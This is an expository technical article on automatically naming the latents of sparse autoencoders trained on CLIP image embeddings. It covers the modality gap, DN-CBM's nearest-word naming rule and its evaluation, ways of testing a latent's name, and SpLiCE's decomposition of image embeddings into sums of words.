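# Naming the latents of vision sparse autoencoders with text embeddings and captions

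## CLIP, sparse autoencoders and what a name for a latent claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal representation of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that may hold many thousands. Researchers developed the technique mainly on language models and have since applied it to vision models, often to CLIP, a pair of encoders for images and text that OpenAI published in 2021. The SAE has one unit for each direction, called a latent (papers also say feature, node, neuron or concept). A latent is active on some images and zero on the rest. Ideally, the images that activate it share something recognisable, such as stripes, fog or people asleep.

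Training an SAE requires no labels, so its latents have no names. Explaining a classifier's decision through them, or suppressing one that picks up an unwanted cue, requires knowing what each stands for, and there are too many to inspect by hand. Some automatic methods pick the word whose CLIP embedding is nearest the latent's direction in the dictionary. Others build the dictionary from words. A third group shows a multimodal model the images that activate the latent most and asks for a description.

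### How CLIP relates images to words

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the web. One encoder turns an image into a vector, the other turns a text into a vector of the same size, and these vectors are the embeddings. In a training batch of $N$ pairs there are $N^2$ ways of putting an image with a text, of which $N$ are real. The loss falls when the real pairs become more similar and the $N^2-N$ false ones less so. Half of it measures how well each image picks out its own text:

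$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of the $i$-th image and the $i$-th text, both scaled to length 1. The other half of the loss swaps the roles of images and texts. The temperature $\tau$ is learned. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives its final value in CLIP as 1/100, so raising a text's similarity by 0.01 multiplies its term in the sum by about 2.7.

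Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\cos(u,v)=u\cdot v/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For vectors of length 1 it equals the dot product $x_i\cdot y_j$ in the loss, so it is the natural measure in CLIP's space because training adjusted this quantity. It also lets CLIP classify images with no further training, by embedding a sentence such as "A photo of a tabby cat" for every class and choosing the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Naming a latent by its nearest word is the same operation with a dictionary direction in place of the image.

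Matching images and captions do not land in the same place, however. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 captioned photographs from the MSCOCO collection and subtracted the average text embedding from the average image embedding:

$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

The difference had length 0.82 on a sphere of radius 1. This separation between image and text embeddings is called the modality gap. Embeddings of each kind also lie within a narrow cone. The average cosine between two arbitrary photographs was 0.47 in CLIP's vision transformer, and the average between two arbitrary captions was 0.51 in its text encoder. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* that cosines between images and text cluster closer to zero. A photograph therefore tends to lie nearer to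 an unrelated photograph than to a caption.

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the start of training, when two randomly initialised encoders already map their inputs into different cones, and argue that the contrastive loss then preserves the distance. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several competing explanations, including mismatched pairs, insufficient training and an imbalance of information between images and captions, and notes that attempts to narrow the gap after training may degrade performance. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as pronounced in CLIP-like models.

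Even the right word can therefore have a modest cosine with a vector made from images. The cosine is useful for ranking words against each other, but not as a measure of correctness on a scale that ends at 1. SpLiCE, a method from Bhalla and colleagues, writes an image embedding as a sparse sum of word embeddings. Before comparing the two kinds of embedding, it subtracts the average image embedding from the image embeddings and the average word embedding from the word embeddings.

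### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Researchers first tried to name the network's own neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 that responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. A common explanation is that a network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them along overlapping directions. Because few of these things appear in any one image, the overlap does limited harm to the network, but it makes single neurons much harder to interpret.

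An SAE tries to recover those directions. In the version that Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) use in *Discover-then-Name*, the input is a CLIP image embedding $a$ with $d$ coordinates, and the code $z$ has $h$ coordinates, with $h$ much larger than $d$:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^{\top}a),\qquad \hat a=W_D^{\top}z=\sum_{c=1}^{h}z_c\,p_c$$

The encoder $W_E$ is linear, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The number $z_c$ is the activation of latent $c$ on this image. The vector $p_c$ is its decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat a$ in proportion to its activation. The activation changes from image to image; the direction stays fixed once training ends. Training minimises

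$$\mathcal{L}=\|\hat a-a\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations times a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, add a bias vector to the sum and hold every decoder direction at length 1. Without some such constraint the SAE could evade the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

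A popular variant drops the penalty and fixes the number of active latents. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) gives the rule as $z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}x+b_{enc})$, which keeps the $k$ highest values and sets the others to zero. An auxiliary loss counters dead latents, which have stopped activating. In language-model experiments, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that a TopK code disturbed the model's predictions less than the alternatives at a fixed sparsity and reconstruction error.

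The "few directions" can number in the hundreds in vision. Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on layers inside CLIP's vision transformer and counted 300 to 700 active latents per image patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2. The choice of layer also affects how latents can be named. Rao and colleagues train on CLIP's final output, where images and texts share a space, so they can compare a decoder direction directly with a word's embedding. Their classifier, DN-CBM, depends on this comparison. The layers inside the transformer don't share a space with text embeddings, so Joseph and colleagues used a form of steering instead. They set a latent's activation to a chosen strength and observed which words CLIP's output moved towards.

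Neither loss measures whether a latent is meaningful. Rao and colleagues say that sparsity does not guarantee interpretable latents, but that they found many through inspection.

### What a name asserts

To name a latent "bridge" is to assert that it is active on images that show a bridge and inactive on images that do not. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put this formally for the neurons of language models, and the definition carries over to images almost unchanged. Let $Q$ be a set of test inputs and $S_E$ the inputs that fit the description $E$. The description is right if, for every $q$ in $Q$,

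$$a(q)>0 \iff q\in S_E$$

The name "bridge" can be wrong about a latent in two ways. The latent may stay at zero on an image of a bridge, or it may activate on an image without one. Huang and colleagues use "precision" to mean the share of inputs fitting the description on which the unit is active, and "recall" to mean the share of activating inputs that fit the description.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows with an example why both are necessary. A unit is active on pets, and the test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Four candidate names score as follows.

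| Name | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

For a latent that fires on pets, the name "animal" is too generic but has the same recall as "pet". The name "dog" is too specific but has the same precision as "pet". A test that measures only recall or only precision will therefore miss one of these errors.

The yes-or-no definition is stricter than most uses require, and it discards information because activations vary in strength. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore treat a name as an approximation to the whole function from input to activation. Under either definition, a name describes what activates the latent, not what the latent does to the model's output. Huang and colleagues test the effect on output separately, by replacing a neuron's activation with the value it takes on a different input.

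### How a name goes wrong

Sometimes no word fits a latent because the latent doesn't represent a single concept. Rao and colleagues asked people whether a latent's top-activating images, those in a dataset on which it is most active, shared an interpretable concept. Ratings were lower for latents with lower alignment scores, where the alignment score is the cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its assigned word. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a MonoSemanticity score that can help detect this problem before a name is assigned. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly the images activate the latent. A low score suggests that the latent responds to a mix of unrelated images. A high score shows that the encoder used to measure similarity gives the images similar embeddings. This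 is weaker evidence of a single concept than it may seem, since images can resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with the latent.

In other cases the latent is coherent, but the vocabulary, the fixed list of permitted names, has no word for it. Rao and colleagues used the 20,000 most frequent English words, with no phrases. Two of their latents were both named "bridges", although the images showed two different types. Once they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each latent got the matching phrase. When they removed the original word, the latents were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent bridge of the corresponding type. Someone who read "prague" without seeing the images would have misunderstood a coherent latent.

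Finally, a method may miss the right word even when it is in the vocabulary. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe a latent that several naming methods called "spider" or "garden spider", although "spider web" was also in the vocabulary. Nearly all the latent's top images contain a spider, but the fifth shows a web without one, and the latent was only weakly active on images generated from the spider names.

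These failures need different repairs. A better vocabulary would not fix an incoherent latent, which calls for a different SAE or for leaving the latent unnamed. A longer list of words would not have helped with the spider web either. The failures can look identical because each produces a mislabelled latent, one whose name does not describe the images that activate it. The bridge experiment suggests adding the word one believes to be right to the vocabulary and checking whether the method selects it.

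### How researchers test a name

The oldest test is human rating. Raters see the top-activating images and say whether the name fits. With $T$ for the set of top images, the score is

$$s_{\text{human}}=\frac{|\{x\in T:\ \text{raters judge that } x \text{ shows the name}\}|}{|T|}$$

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this test measures only recall. "Animal" gets a perfect score for the pet unit despite being too broad, and "spider" would score nearly as well for the web latent. The test also ignores every image below the top-activating ones. When Oikarinen and Weng switched off ResNet-50's neurons one at a time and measured the change in its predictions, the 100 images, out of 50,000, that activated a neuron most accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect on average. These were ordinary neurons, not SAE latents. An SAE latent is zero on most images, so its top images may well represent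 it better, but that needs checking for each SAE.

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned the procedure round with the generated-image test, which starts from the name and ends at the activations. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the name, the network processes them along with a control set of natural images, and a score compares the two sets of activations. One of their scores is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more than the control image does. With $G$ for the generated images and $R$ for the controls,

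$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{|G|\,|R|}\sum_{g\in G}\sum_{r\in R}\mathbf{1}[a(r)<a(g)]$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The formula as written counts a tie as 0, so an SAE latent that is zero on both sets would score 0 because it ties on every pair. The usual convention of counting a tie as half would give it 0.5. The other score in CoSy is the difference between the two mean activations divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

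Work on SAE latents often reports a simpler figure, the mean activation on $M$ generated images divided by the latent's maximum on a dataset $\mathcal X$ of real ones. Bouanani and colleagues call it diffusion mean activation:

$$\mathrm{DMA}=\frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}a(g_m)}{\max_{x\in\mathcal X}a(x)}$$

Dividing by the maximum makes latents with different ranges comparable, but a single image in the dataset with an unusually high activation can lower the score. A high score alone does not show that the latent is selective, because it may fire on many prompts, so Bouanani and colleagues also report AUC against 500 random photographs.

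Kopf and colleagues checked their test on the output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, whose correct names are known. True class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen ones between 0.44 and 0.49. The test has since become a standard benchmark, and *LINE* (2026) uses it to compare methods for naming neurons. It depends on the image generator, which may not have been trained on the concept and works poorly for abstract names such as "white objects". Bouanani and colleagues could not run the test for skin lesions because they had no suitable generator.

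A more serious objection is that CoSy favours names that are too specific. Suppose a latent is active on all cats but is named "black cat". Every generated image of a black cat activates it and few control images do, so the score is close to perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues measured this bias by randomly deleting half of a correct concept's labels and checking whether the score dropped. CoSy's form of AUC dropped noticeably for only 53% of units and its mean-difference score for 60%, while passing required more than 90%. They also doubled the number of labels at random, to imitate a name that is too generic, and in this second test recall never dropped. Only five of 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity between activations and labels, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

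Correlation is the basis of the remaining standard test, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced to vision. An image-text model estimates how far each of a set of real images shows the name, and the score is the correlation between those estimates and the latent's activations. They used SigLIP, a relative of CLIP whose training treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no decision, and which therefore suits images that show several things at once. In the form that Bouanani and colleagues call the simulation correlation score (SCS), with $\phi$ for SigLIP's embedding, $t$ for the name and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function,

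$$u(x)=\sigma\big(\cos(\phi(x),\phi(t))\big),\qquad \mathrm{SCS}=\mathrm{corr}\big(a(x),\,u(x)\big)$$

taken over a held-out set of images. Oikarinen and Weng had first calibrated SigLIP's outputs against ImageNet labels so that they behaved like probabilities. The later formula omits that step. A cosine cannot leave the range from −1 to 1, so the sigmoid stays between 0.27 and 0.73, where it is nearly a straight line, and SCS comes close to a correlation with the raw cosine.

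The choice of images matters as much as the formula. Huang and colleagues imagine a language-model neuron that responds only to "2000" but is named "year 2000 and 2001". Half the name is false, but a sample of the five strongest examples and five random ones will almost never include "2001", so the correlation can still be perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues found in practice that correlation passed their checks on a uniform sample but failed the check for generic names when top examples made up half the sample.

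SCS also depends on which concepts the model that supplies the estimates can recognise. If SigLIP cannot recognise a concept, a correct name for it scores badly. If SigLIP shares a confusion with the model that chose the name, a wrong name can score well, which is why Oikarinen and Weng insist on different models for the two jobs. CLIP and SigLIP are different models, but they may still share confusions because both learned from captioned images, and a caption that mentions a spider may well leave out the web.

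## Naming a latent by the word nearest its decoder direction

The naming method that takes the least work needs no real or generated images, unlike every test of a name described so far. When an SAE is trained on CLIP's output, its decoder directions share a space with word embeddings, so we can name a latent with the word whose embedding is closest to its decoder direction. Rao and colleagues make the fullest case for this rule in their work on DN-CBM.

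DN-CBM is a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that scores an image on a list of readable concepts and then classifies it by a weighted sum of those scores. Earlier models of this type started from the list. Researchers typically asked a language model what a class such as a crosswalk looks like, got back words such as "intersection", "street" and "stripes", and trained a layer to detect them. They had to repeat this for every new set of classes, and they had no guarantee that CLIP could detect the suggested concepts. Rao and colleagues give an example in which one such model's explanation for a picture of a raft includes the concept "the water is hot to the touch", which a photograph cannot show. DN-CBM instead first finds the directions CLIP uses and then looks for words that fit them.

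### From images to named latents

Rao and colleagues take their images from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web, and ignore the captions. They run each image through CLIP's image encoder once and store the pooled output, a single vector for the whole picture. This vector has 1,024 coordinates for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which they use for most of their naming tests.

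They then trained the SAE on the stored vectors for 200 epochs (passes through the data), resampling latents every 10 epochs. They tried dictionaries two, four and eight times as large as the embedding, five learning rates and five weights for the L1 penalty. They kept the SAE with an expansion factor of 8 (8,192 latents), a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$ and an L1 weight of $3\times10^{-5}$.

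To choose among the candidate SAEs, they replaced CLIP's image embeddings with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how well CLIP could still classify ImageNet pictures by comparing them with the class names. This criterion suits the purpose because it favors SAEs that preserve the information that relates images to text. However, it ignores sparsity, and the winning SAE had the lowest L1 weight of the five.

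For the vocabulary, they take the 20,000 most frequent English words and embed each with CLIP's text encoder $\mathcal T$. Latent $c$, with decoder direction $p_c$, then receives the name

$$s_c=\arg\max_{v\in\mathcal V}\ \cos\big(p_c,\mathcal T(v)\big)$$

where $\mathcal V$ is the vocabulary. Anyone who checks this against the original will find "arg min" in the published equation, and again in a restatement from January 2026. Read literally, that would give each latent the word pointing furthest away from it. The surrounding text speaks of the closest word and the highest cosine similarity, so the equation contains a misprint.

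The naming step takes very little compute. With the 8,192 decoder directions stacked in one matrix and the 20,000 word embeddings in another, all scaled to length 1, a single matrix product gives all 164 million cosines. Each latent is then named with the word that has the highest cosine. The method needs no captioning model or probe images. Because the vocabulary is generic, it also needs no new word list when the classification task changes, and Rao and colleagues reuse the same named latents for classifiers on several datasets. To get different names, one can change the vocabulary and rerun the product without retraining the SAE.

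However, a frequency list contains brands, abbreviations and fragments as well as ordinary nouns, so DN-CBM has latents named "swarovski", "nhl" and "clic".

### Why a direction should resemble a word

The SAE never sees any text during training, so it is not obvious that its directions should lie near words at all. Rao and colleagues call the match surprising, but they also give a reason to expect it. Suppose that the SAE has succeeded in splitting CLIP's embeddings into separate concepts, and that an image contains only one of them. All latents but $c$ are then zero, and the reconstruction reduces to

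$$\hat a=z_c\,p_c,\qquad \cos\big(z_c\,p_c,\mathcal T(v)\big)=\cos\big(p_c,\mathcal T(v)\big)$$

for any positive activation $z_c$, because cosine similarity ignores length. Comparing the decoder direction with a word is therefore the same as comparing that word with the SAE's reconstruction of a picture containing this concept alone. CLIP's training raised the cosine between pictures and their captions, so the closest word should be the one CLIP expects in the caption of such a picture.

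The modality gap does little to weaken this argument. Suppose every word embedding is the sum of a part $m$ that all words share and a part $r_v$ specific to the word. The dot product of the latent's direction $p_c$ with the word embedding is then $p_c\cdot m+p_c\cdot r_v$. The first term is the same for every word, so it can lower all the similarities together but cannot change which word is nearest.

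A shared part on the image side is more troublesome. If $p_c$ contains some of what all images have in common, that component will be closer to some words than to others, which makes those words more likely to be chosen whatever the latent responds to. An SAE can keep the common part out of its directions by storing it in a bias vector $b$, which it adds to every reconstruction. The paper's equations omit this vector, but the slides by Rao and colleagues include it. With a bias, the reconstruction of a picture containing a single concept is $z_cp_c+b$, so the equivalence is no longer exact. The naming rule compares words with the latent's contribution alone. This is arguably the better comparison, but CLIP's training doesn't directly support it, because CLIP was never trained to match captions to such contributions.

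The assumption of a single concept is the weaker one. Photographs show many things at once, and CLIP was trained on whole photographs paired with whole captions, so a vector built from one latent is unlike anything the image encoder produced during training. Only experiments can show whether the word nearest to that vector is still informative.

### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to see how the rule behaves. Let a latent have the decoder direction $(0.28, 0.96)$, and let the embeddings of two candidate names be $(0.8, 0.6)$ for "spider" and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "spider web". All three vectors have length 1, so the cosines are plain dot products:

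$$\cos(p,\text{spider})=0.28\times0.8+0.96\times0.6=0.80$$

$$\cos(p,\text{spider web})=0.28\times0.6+0.96\times0.8=0.936$$

The latent becomes "spider web". If "spider web" is missing from the vocabulary, as it would be from any list of single words, the same latent becomes "spider". Nothing about the latent has changed, and the only trace of the loss is an alignment score of 0.80 where 0.936 was possible. A user who sees only the shorter list has no way of knowing that a better name existed. (In the real case from Bouanani and colleagues, the vocabulary did contain "spider web".)

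A bias can change which word is nearest to the reconstruction. If the SAE in the same example has a bias of $(0.5, 0)$ and the latent is active at 0.5, the reconstruction is $(0.64, 0.48)$, which points exactly in the direction of "spider". At an activation of 2, the reconstruction is $(1.06, 1.92)$, and "spider web" is again the nearest, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 compared with 0.91 for "spider". A name based on the reconstruction would therefore depend on how strongly the latent fired, while the rule in DN-CBM gives the same name at every strength.

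Real similarities are much lower than these. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* describes even the cosines of matching pairs as far from the ideal of 1. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) also name latents by matching decoder directions to words, after subtracting the SAE's bias from the text embeddings. They accept a name only if its cosine exceeds 0.42 and is at least twice that of the runner-up. Just over 120 concepts passed. The smallest SAE they trained had 4,096 latents, so at most about 3% of a dictionary got a name by this standard.

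The second condition is strict. The latent in the worked example would fail it, since 0.936 is far less than twice 0.80, and so would any latent whose two best words are near-synonyms. A latent can therefore fail the rule and still have the right name. But the rule does guard against naming meaningless directions, since taking the maximum always returns some word. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.03, and the highest of 20,000 independent draws would average about 0.13. Word embeddings cluster in a cone and are far from independent, so 0.13 is only a rough guide to how high a meaningless latent might score.

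### The latents on show

Rao and colleagues give eight impressive examples of named latents, covering colours and textures ("turquoise", "pink", "striped"), things in a scene ("sunglasses", "fog", "silhouette") and states with no fixed appearance ("asleep", "smiling"). For each, they show the top-activating images from ImageNet, Places365, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, none of which they used to train the SAE or choose the name. The latent named "asleep" is active on sleeping animals of different species, whereas a detector for one kind of animal lying down would not be. This is decent evidence that a direction can capture something fairly abstract and that its nearest word can describe it.

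Other names fit their images more loosely. The images for "column" include a rocket, an elongated truck and an underwater animal, all long and narrow. Those for "spheres" include apples, snails and round-looking birds. In the SAE for one of CLIP's vision transformers, "pupil" covers the eyes of people, other mammals and insects. Where a dataset has few pictures of eyes, the top images show things with a similar shape, such as sunflowers, a flower pot seen from above and a wheel. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents follow a visual feature across very different objects, and the images support this. However, the names match the images less closely than the images match each other. A latent named "bros" responds to two of something, whether people, dogs, rats or cats. "Pair" would be a better name, and "bros" would mislead anyone who saw it in an explanation without the images.

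Rao and colleagues selected all eight of their main examples from latents with high alignment scores. They acknowledge this and report that names become less accurate as the score falls, which their user study supports. The examples therefore show that the method can produce good names, but not how often it does. A later replication, *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, found many active latents misaligned with their names.

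Rao and colleagues take the link between score and accuracy as a sign that a larger vocabulary should improve the names, since a low score may often mean that the vocabulary lacks the right word. Their experiments with added phrases support this for a few latents. They also acknowledge that the concepts learned from CC3M were rather coarse. For example, they found no latents for the body parts that distinguish bird species, and adding words would not help if the SAE has not learned such latents.

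### The SUN Attributes test

Hand-picked examples cannot show how names perform on ordinary images, and few datasets carry labels that would allow a check. Rao and colleagues used SUN Attributes, a collection of scene photographs that people have labelled with 102 attributes. For each photograph they compared the attributes that the latents indicated with those in the labels, using the Jaccard index:

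$$J=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{11}+M_{10}+M_{01}}$$

Here $M_{11}$ counts the attributes that are both labelled and predicted, $M_{10}$ those labelled but not predicted, and $M_{01}$ those predicted but not labelled. Attributes absent from both lists do not count, so correctly leaving out the dozens that don't apply does not raise the score. The final score is the average over all photographs, given here as a percentage.

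To map 8,192 latents to 102 attributes, Rao and colleagues replaced the 20,000-word vocabulary with the attributes and gave each latent the nearest one. Most latents stand for things outside the list but would also be given an attribute, so they discarded latents whose alignment score fell below a threshold, along with any that never activated. They merged the remaining latents that shared an attribute into one compound unit, whose activation is the highest among its members. They then used held-out photographs to set an activation cut-off for each attribute, above which it counted as present.

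The named latents scored 18.3. As a baseline, Rao and colleagues skipped the SAE, took the cosine between each photograph's embedding and each attribute's text embedding, and set the cut-offs in the same way. This direct retrieval scored 22.0. If a photograph has ten labelled attributes and a method predicts ten, three correct predictions give a Jaccard index of 17.6, and four give 25. Both methods are wrong more often than right, and much of the error must come from CLIP, the cut-offs or the labels, since the baseline uses no latents.

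DN-CBM's score of 18.3 and the baseline's 22.0 both rest on the same comparison between CLIP's images and words, so the 3.7-point shortfall comes from going through named latents. The SAE may lack latents for some attributes, some latents may have been matched to the wrong attribute, and the filter may have removed good latents. The test cannot separate these causes. Although the SAE had not been trained on these attributes or photographs, its latents still recovered more than four-fifths of the baseline's score.

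Rao and colleagues also cite a score of 15.7 for earlier work "under a similar setting", which would put DN-CBM ahead. They attribute it to *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023). The method in that paper starts from a given list of concepts, computes the cosine between the image and each concept, and learns on-off switches for each image that determine which cosines reach the classifier. However, the paper has no experiment on SUN. The score appears in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which tests the method on SUN with a CLIP vision transformer and compares the switches with each photograph's labels. A newer model in the same paper, which uses a hierarchy of concepts, scores 16.8.

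The comparison with 15.7 is weaker than it looks. The image encoders differ, since Rao and colleagues use ResNet-50 for their main tests of naming. More importantly, the earlier method's switches were trained on scene classification, with a penalty that keeps most of them off. That training did not encourage them to turn on for an attribute that is plainly visible but useless for telling the classes apart. DN-CBM's lead may also come partly from the cut-off fitted for each attribute on held-out photographs. The direct retrieval baseline had its cut-offs fitted the same way, so it is the better comparison.

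Even that comparison bears only indirectly on the names DN-CBM gives in normal use. The test removes poorly aligned latents and matches the rest to 102 attributes, whereas DN-CBM normally names every latent from a list of 20,000 words. A latent can also score well through correlation. If it responds to open water and its nearest attribute is about boats, it will be scored as correct on many photographs of lakes and harbours without detecting boats.

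### A later version from the same group

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, where Rao and colleagues developed DN-CBM, have since revised the method but kept its central idea. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) restate the naming rule using "argmax" and criticize DN-CBM for its limited vocabulary and imprecise names. Their changes include a larger, more fine-grained vocabulary and a text encoding adapted to the model's architecture, which they found necessary for accurate names.

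They also change what the SAE learns from. Instead of one vector per image it receives one per patch, after a smoothing step that makes patches of the same object resemble each other. They train it in nested layers, so that the first few latents must reconstruct the input as well as they can alone and later ones add detail. To find out which latents belong together, they compute

$$C_{uv}=\frac{\sum_{p:\,u,v\in B(p)}A_{vp}}{\sum_{p:\,v\in B(p)}A_{vp}}$$

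where $A_{vp}$ is the activation of latent $v$ on patch $p$ and $B(p)$ is the set of latents active there. The result is the share of $v$'s total activation that falls on patches where $u$ is active too. If it exceeds a threshold, $u$ becomes a parent of $v$, as "turtle" might be for "leatherback turtle" or "turtle shell". Working with patches matters here, because across whole images "field" could pass for a parent of "cow". The naming step then takes these relations into account when it matches directions to words.

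The nested SAE design weakens the original argument for decoder matching, because a later latent tends to learn what the earlier ones leave out. The direction for "leatherback turtle" may mostly hold the difference between that species and turtles in general, while a parent latent represents the turtle itself. The child would then rarely be active without its parent, so almost no real patch would match a reconstruction from the child's direction alone, and the word nearest that direction may not be the animal's name.

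## Starting from words: sparse decomposition of CLIP embeddings

An SAE learns its directions first, and someone then has to work out what they mean. Bhalla and colleagues object to this order, arguing that attaching meanings to arbitrary directions is hard and has made such methods unreliable. SpLiCE builds its dictionary from words instead, and it needs no training. For each image, a solver finds a few words whose CLIP embeddings, when weighted and added together, approximate the image's embedding. Each dictionary entry already has a name because it is CLIP's own embedding of a word, such as "coffee".

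*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) provides a way to compare the two approaches by the cone each dictionary spans, which is the set of all nonnegative weighted sums of its vectors. An SAE like the one in DN-CBM learns its cone from image embeddings. In SpLiCE the word list fixes the cone in advance, so the method works only as well as image embeddings fit inside that cone.

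### A dictionary made from captions

Bhalla and colleagues took their words from the captions of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-text pairs from the web that many versions of CLIP were trained on. They removed captions marked as not safe for work, then removed entries until no two had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped any two-word phrase whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of its two words' embeddings, since such a phrase adds nothing to the words themselves. They kept the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, such as "birthday party", from what remained. The list is the same for every task, and no expert or language model chose its entries.

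The modality gap does more harm here than in nearest-word naming. A component shared by all words cannot change which word is nearest, but it stays in every sum of words. Nonnegative sums of vectors from the text cone remain in the text cone, and images lie elsewhere. SpLiCE therefore centres the two kinds of embedding separately:

$$z=\frac{f(x)-\mu_{\text{img}}}{\|f(x)-\mu_{\text{img}}\|},\qquad c_j=\frac{g(t_j)-\mu_{\text{con}}}{\|g(t_j)-\mu_{\text{con}}\|}$$

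Here $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $x$ is the image and $t_j$ the $j$-th word. $\mu_{\text{img}}$ is the average embedding of the MSCOCO training images, and $\mu_{\text{con}}$ is the average embedding of the vocabulary. SpLiCE turns a decomposition back into an ordinary CLIP embedding by adding $\mu_{\text{img}}$ to the sum and rescaling the result to length 1.

Centring could remove content along with the modality gap. To check, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the mean image embedding, $\mu_{\text{img}}$, and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These terms mostly describe photographs on the web in general rather than their subjects. They also report that after centring, the average cosine is zero among images, among texts and between the two. But subtracting the averages produces this result almost automatically, so it does not show that the embeddings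 of a picture of coffee and the word "coffee" now point the same way.

### Choosing the weights

Ideally, the solver would find the smallest set of words whose weighted sum has a cosine of at least $1-\epsilon$ with $z$. Searching all subsets of 15,000 words is hopeless, so SpLiCE solves an easier problem, the nonnegative lasso:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|Cw-z\|_2^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

The columns of $C$ are the centred word vectors, and $w$ holds their weights. The objective has the same two terms as the SAE's loss, but the dictionary is fixed and the solver computes a new $w$ for each image. With $\lambda$ around 0.2 to 0.3, most images get between 5 and 20 words. This target is based partly on earlier research, which found that people understood explanations best when they contained fewer than 32 concepts.

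Suppose that the dictionary has only two words, "bridge" at $(1,0)$ and "fog" at $(0,1)$, and that the image is $z=(0.8,0.6)$. Because the words are perpendicular, the problem splits into one equation per word:

$$w_j=\max(c_j\cdot z-\lambda,\ 0)$$

With $\lambda=0.25$ the weights are 0.55 for "bridge" and 0.35 for "fog". The penalty shortens the weighted sum, but its cosine with the image is still 0.997. With $\lambda=0.65$ only "bridge" has a nonzero weight, 0.15, and the cosine drops to 0.80.

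Real words have overlapping embeddings, so the weight the lasso gives one word depends on the others. If "dog" is $(1,0)$, "puppy" is $(0.8,0.6)$ and the image is exactly $(1,0)$, ranking by cosine puts "puppy" second with 0.8. The lasso at $\lambda=0.25$ gives "dog" a weight of 0.75 and "puppy" a weight of 0, because "dog" already accounts for what "puppy" would explain.

The decomposition allows only non-negative weights because negative ones would be hard to interpret. Few concepts have a meaningful opposite ("tiger" has none), and even antonyms do not point in opposite directions in CLIP, so a negative weight on "day" would not mean "night". Over 71 antonym pairs, Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it, whereas opposite directions would give −1.

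### When a short list of words should be enough

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions under which an image embedding has a sparse decomposition of this kind:

1. Each image or text involves only a few concepts.
2. CLIP's embeddings depend on those concepts and not on non-semantic factors, such as camera orientation, lighting or the choice between synonyms.
3. The embeddings are linear in the concepts.
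4. An image and a text with the same concepts get the same embedding.

Their proof also uses a fifth condition, that the vector for each concept is the embedding of its word. They do not claim that any of these conditions holds exactly in practice, and their examples conflict with the one on non-semantic factors. One decomposition contains "macro shot" and another contains "blackandwhite bw", and they conclude from these that CLIP encodes perspective and lighting.

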